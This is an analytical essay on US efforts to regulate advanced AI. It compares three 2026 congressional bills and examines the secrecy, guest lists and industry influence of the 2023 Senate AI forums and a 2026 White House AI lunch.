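By 4 December Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a change from the Senate's September draft.

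They would treat the company in the earlier example differently, if its model is advanced enough to be covered. Under the MONITOR Act, from the California Democrat Adam Schiff, the company would need approval before releasing the model. Of the three, this licensing system is the closest to what Altman, Hawley and Blumenthal wanted in 2023. Under Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, independent organizations would evaluate the model, but it would have no binding federal safety standards to meet. Obernolte, who had led the original version, had not formally joined the new one.

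The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the company and test the model before even its own staff could use it. The model would have to meet government standards, and the developer would be liable if the model's unintended actions harmed outsiders. The debate in 2023 had been about release to the public, but a model could cause harm, or help build a more powerful successor, before any customer sees it. The bill responds to this danger by requiring testing before internal use and by letting the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.

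That power would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began at NIST as the AI Safety Institute. In 2023 a new regulator and NIST had looked like alternatives. The SAFE AI Act would combine them by giving a body with NIST's technical background the power to issue orders. But a regulator in the Commerce Department is less independent than the standalone agency Musk described. The president can dismiss the commerce secretary, so how often the government blocked a model could depend on who was president.

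The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties: the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. They released an outline on 19 November that included civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

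None of the three is law, and any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Schumer's spokesperson promised "comprehensive legislation" from the new majority. Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat who is challenging Schumer for majority leader, wants mandatory independent evaluations and a joint committee of both chambers on AI. In a letter to the two rivals, the Office of Sen. Hickenlooper (2026) complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and suggested a select committee on AI. Schumer had held the forums because AI falls under no single committee, a problem that either proposal would permanently address.

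McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expected stiff opposition from the Trump administration because of its hands-off policy. In practice, the administration has been less hands-off. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalize what the administration already does. They also write that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A later administration could drop these arrangements, but a law would last until Congress changed it. To pass one, Democrats will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto.

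## Secrecy and corporate access

Critics of the forum objected to holding it in private, to barring most senators from asking questions, and to the guest list. They often combined these complaints, but each needs its own reply, because a public session could have had the same guests and a private one could have let every senator ask questions.

### The closed doors

Elizabeth Warren, a member of Schumer's leadership team, attacked his plan before the forum began. She said that if tech billionaires want to lobby for rules that protect their near-monopolies, "they can do that out in public", according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023). Josh Hawley refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech", as Jalonick and O'Brien reported. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, thanked Schumer for organizing the day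 but said that Congress "has always conducted its business in the sunshine", according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer claims ‘some consensus’ on AI legislation* (2023).

Senators often meet executives in private. Richard Blumenthal, for example, said he had met Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, before Smith testified to his subcommittee on 12 September, the day before the forum. A private talk with one senator is ordinary lobbying. The forum was closer to taking evidence, which the public can normally watch, because more than 60 senators heard the same speakers at once, in a meeting that Schumer presented as the first step towards legislation.

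Schumer replied that he wanted an "unvarnished" conversation. Mike Rounds, his Republican co-host, said companies might speak "a little more freely" in private, according to Fox News' *Warren blasts closed-door Senate AI meeting, calls for immediate regulation*. There is little evidence that they did. Zuckerberg, Krishna and Musk also made their main points in public. The sharpest exchanges that leaked began when Harris and Raji challenged executives, and both critics also spoke about the forum in public. Executives may have made franker remarks that never leaked.

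Rounds had also argued that privacy would prevent grandstanding. Mike Capps, head of the AI company Howso and a guest at the seventh forum, agreed. He told Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, that the closed sessions kept the discussion focused, with no senator trying to create a moment for television. He saw about 80 congressional staff taking notes. He also saw panelists disagree with one another, but not senators. At the first forum, though, the ban on questions alone would have stopped most of the grandstanding, even with cameras in the room.

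### No questions and no oath

"I'm a U.S. senator and I don't get to ask questions," Warren complained to Raw Story as she left. Hawley wanted the executives to testify under oath, since witnesses who knowingly lie under oath can be charged with perjury. Warren acknowledged that hearings swear in witnesses only "in some cases", so senators' inability to ask questions probably mattered more than the lack of an oath.

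At a hearing, senators can ask witnesses to clarify vague claims. A senator could have asked Zuckerberg whether Meta had tested his claim about web searches and biological weapons. Senators can also raise subjects outside the agenda. When reporters asked Warren whether she had been able to question Musk about his Starlink satellite service and the war in Ukraine, she pointed out that the forum's format did not allow it.

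Cynthia Lummis guessed that the rule was a courtesy to the guests, "so that they would not get challenged". Warren also objected that senators who sit in silence learn nothing about one another's views, which they need to know to build a majority for a bill. She told Raw Story that there was "no bumping against each other" on the issues.

Lummis nonetheless left impressed. She had missed all three summer briefings and had expected "a nothingburger", she told reporters in remarks Miller collected. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, had expected sniping and found the discussion cordial. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, thought bringing the guests together mattered more than anything they said, because they were competitors who "don't sit down and talk to each other". That is an exaggeration, since Microsoft, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic had, as Confino noted, formed a trade group called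 the Frontier Model Forum two months earlier.

Lummis's reaction is good evidence that a senator new to the subject could learn a lot in a morning, but weaker evidence that what she learned was accurate. Rounds suggested a partial safeguard when he told the Washington Examiner that the guests "compete with one another" and held different views. Rivals can correct each other where their interests clash, as they did over open-source models and licensing, but this safeguard fails where their interests coincide. For example, no AI company had much reason to argue against more public money for AI research.

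### Who was in the room

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the nonprofit AI Now Institute, did not attend but estimated the combined net worth of the people in the room at $550 billion. She found it hard to imagine such a group "meaningfully representing the interests of the broader public". Most of that sum would have belonged to a few guests such as Musk, Gates and Zuckerberg, so the figure reflects their wealth more than how many speakers represented other interests.

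Two weeks before the forum, Raji complained on X of a "severe underrepresentation of civil society, academia and advocacy groups". She suspected that many in government wrongly assumed these groups knew less about the technology, she wrote in the same post, which was quoted in The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation*. Todd Young, another host, called Warren's and Hawley's criticism "unhelpful" and challenged them to name people missing from the list. Raji had already partly answered that challenge by asking for more researchers. Hawley thought the labor and civil rights guests were there to make a meeting of rich executives look better.

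Other critics of the industry saw nothing wrong with the invitations. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, said that "having an exchange of ideas is fine". Ted Cruz called Warren's objection odd, arguing that senators should hear from everybody involved before making up their own minds.

After the forum, Raji was kinder to the organizers. She told Jalonick and O'Brien that they had taken care to make the conversation balanced, "or as balanced as it could be", and that it remained to be seen which voices senators would listen to. She gave a less hopeful account in MIT Technology Review on 25 September. According to Best of AI's summary of that article, *An inside look at Congress’s first AI regulation forum* (2023), she described the day as more an effort to inform and rally senators than a real chance to work out policy. She had tried to correct myths about how well current AI works and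 had called for outside audits, but she was unsure whether senators had taken in her points, because many kept repeating the executives' optimism. This account is in the summarizer's words, so its emphasis may differ slightly from hers.

Maya Wiley, head of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, gave an interview two days after the forum. The episode notes for *Maya Wiley, President and CEO of the Leadership Conference* (Haddad, 2023) describe her as one of only four advocates present. That count is narrow, since eight of the 22 speakers came from labor, civil rights, research or advocacy groups. Wiley said Musk's prediction had taken "the headlines and sound bites" but left out the ways AI was already affecting people's lives.

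She also recalled senators telling the executives that they distrusted the industry because it had blocked their bills. Only the four host senators could join the discussion, so these remarks must have come from them or from conversations around the session. They suggest that at least some senators were not simply deferring to their guests.

### What changed in the later forums

Later forums had broader guest lists. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had told The Daily Beast before the first forum that "we don't let the fox design the henhouse", was a guest at the second. At the third, on the workforce, five of the 15 speakers came from unions and four from the technology industry. By Miller's count, 44 of the 108 speakers at the first six forums, about 41 percent, came from industry, compared with more than half at the first. Julia Stoyanovich of New York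 University, who spoke at the fourth, welcomed the change but was unhappy that the least balanced forum so far had probably been the most visible.

The improvement did not last through the ninth and final forum, on national security, where two of the 21 speakers came from civil society groups and one from a union. Broader speaker lists also did not guarantee equal speaking time. Several people at the fourth forum told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable share of the time. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, could not get back into the discussion to talk about discrimination by banks. Senators' attendance also fell sharply after the first forum, so the more varied groups of speakers addressed fewer people who could vote on a bill.

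Senator Chuck Schumer's office posted statements from the second forum, and the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group later linked to written statements in the appendix to its roadmap. Outsiders could use these to compare what each guest asked for, but could not see how others in the room replied. On the day of the first forum, Schumer had said he would share some of the later forums with the public, according to the Washington Examiner, but all nine stayed closed to the public and the press.

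### The $32 billion

A $32 billion funding figure is the best test of whether access shaped policy. Outside the first forum, Schumer told reporters that "one person said we need a lot of money, $32 billion", to develop AI's benefits, according to the Senate Democrats transcript. He did not name the speaker. Eight months later, the 2024 roadmap set the same figure as a yearly funding target for Congress to reach "as soon as possible".

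The senators credited the figure to the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress had created. Eric Schmidt, who spoke at the first forum, had chaired the commission. He spoke again at the ninth forum, where Schumer asked him the first few questions. People at the session told Miller that Schmidt and most of the industry guests urged more government funding. Matthew Biggs, the head of a union of engineers and technical workers, answered that spending billions of taxpayers' dollars required "strict oversight".

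A request made in private at the forum matched one that later appeared in policy, but showing that the private request caused the later one would require a record of the discussion or early drafts of the roadmap. Schmidt may well have been Schumer's "one person", though any guest could have quoted his commission's figure from its public report. Senators could also have found the figure without the forum, since the commission had finished its work in 2021, two years earlier.

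The purpose of the money also changed. Schumer had linked the $32 billion to "transformational" innovation, his term for work that increases AI's benefits, and had said that limiting the harms might need even more government help. The roadmap's priorities for reaching the $32 billion include research on privacy and transparency and the government's AI Safety Institute, so even if the number came from industry, the senators did not devote the money only to what industry wanted.

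A critic can still read the roadmap as confirmation of Hawley's fear that executives would tell Congress "how to help them make more money", because the senators were firmer about spending than about rules. Drawing on work by Meredith Whittaker, Leach (2026) similarly argues in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* that an earlier proposal by Schmidt's commission for a publicly funded national research infrastructure steered money toward the very large models that suit the industry, in the name of "democratizing" research. The roadmap backs a shared facility of this kind, the National AI Research Resource.

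The senators say in their defense that they were looking for points of agreement among the experts. That would explain why funding came out ahead of regulation, since the guests disagreed much more about the rules. The roadmap also left out Altman's licensing plan, so not every large company with access got what it wanted. The roadmap does encourage developers to consult unions as they build AI, which is close to what Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO asked for after the first forum. But companies can ignore that encouragement, while the spending request came with a figure and a call for speed.

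### Would public hearings have been different?

Leach mainly studies six public hearings called "Oversight of AI", which the Judiciary subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings are a useful comparison with the forum because OpenAI, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia spoke at both. Leach sorted the 21 witnesses by the interests they represented, then went through 15 hours of testimony, marking passages of one to six lines and grouping them into themes.

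Industry witnesses and senators repeated three ideas: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies advance American values by building it. Leach argues that senators picked these ideas up from industry and dropped the caveats. In May 2023, for example, Altman said his company hoped to help cure cancer one day but that its current systems could not. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed "curing cancer" among AI's "enormously productive uses". Raji similarly complained that senators were repeating executives' optimism after the forum.

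Other examples fit the argument less well. Leach pairs a remark by William Dally of Nvidia, that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle", with a similar one by Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey. But Booker spoke in May and Dally in September, so Booker cannot have taken the image from Dally's testimony. Both may have been repeating a cliché. The study also relies on one person's reading, with no count of how often each theme appeared or how often witnesses disputed it.

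Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of 16 participants, but the appendix lists 21 people. It labels eight of them simply as technology industry and gives five more a partial or former tie to it. Industry's share was therefore 38 or 62 percent, depending on whether those five are counted, or somewhere in between if only some are. The first forum's share was 55 percent, which is within that range.

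Leach does not compare the hearings with the forums. If the argument is right, though, opening the forums to the public would have made industry's influence on the terms of debate easier to examine, but would not have prevented it. Readers can check the order of remarks in the hearing transcripts and find, for example, that Booker spoke before Dally. They cannot do this for the first forum, where even the person who asked for $32 billion remains anonymous.

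### The White House lunch of September 2026

Many of the same executives met in Washington again on 29 September 2026 as guests of President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson. According to Kinnard (2026) in *'We can't stifle it'*, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Pichai and Nadella attended. OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, instead of Altman. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI* that Axios had obtained a list of 31 guests. None of those named in these accounts came from a union, a civil rights group or a university.

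The lunch led within hours to an accord on voluntary steps, signed by Trump and leaders of six companies, whereas the 2023 forum had produced no commitments. The steps included stronger internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

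In some ways this meeting was more open than the forum. Trump published the seating chart and the text of the accord, and he spoke to reporters with executives beside him. The White House also released a video of about 24 minutes, according to a Free Republic post by SmokingJoe (2026), *President Trump Participates in a Meeting and Luncheon on Super Intelligence*. The public could therefore read what the companies had promised, which it could not do after the 2023 forum.

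The bargaining behind the promises was less public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had met Trump alone the day before, according to *AI Leaders Powwow With Trump at White House Lunch* (Barmann, 2026). Amodei told reporters after the lunch that AI had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". Reporters relied on another chief executive at the talks for an account of what Amodei had said there, and that executive said only that he had raised safety concerns.
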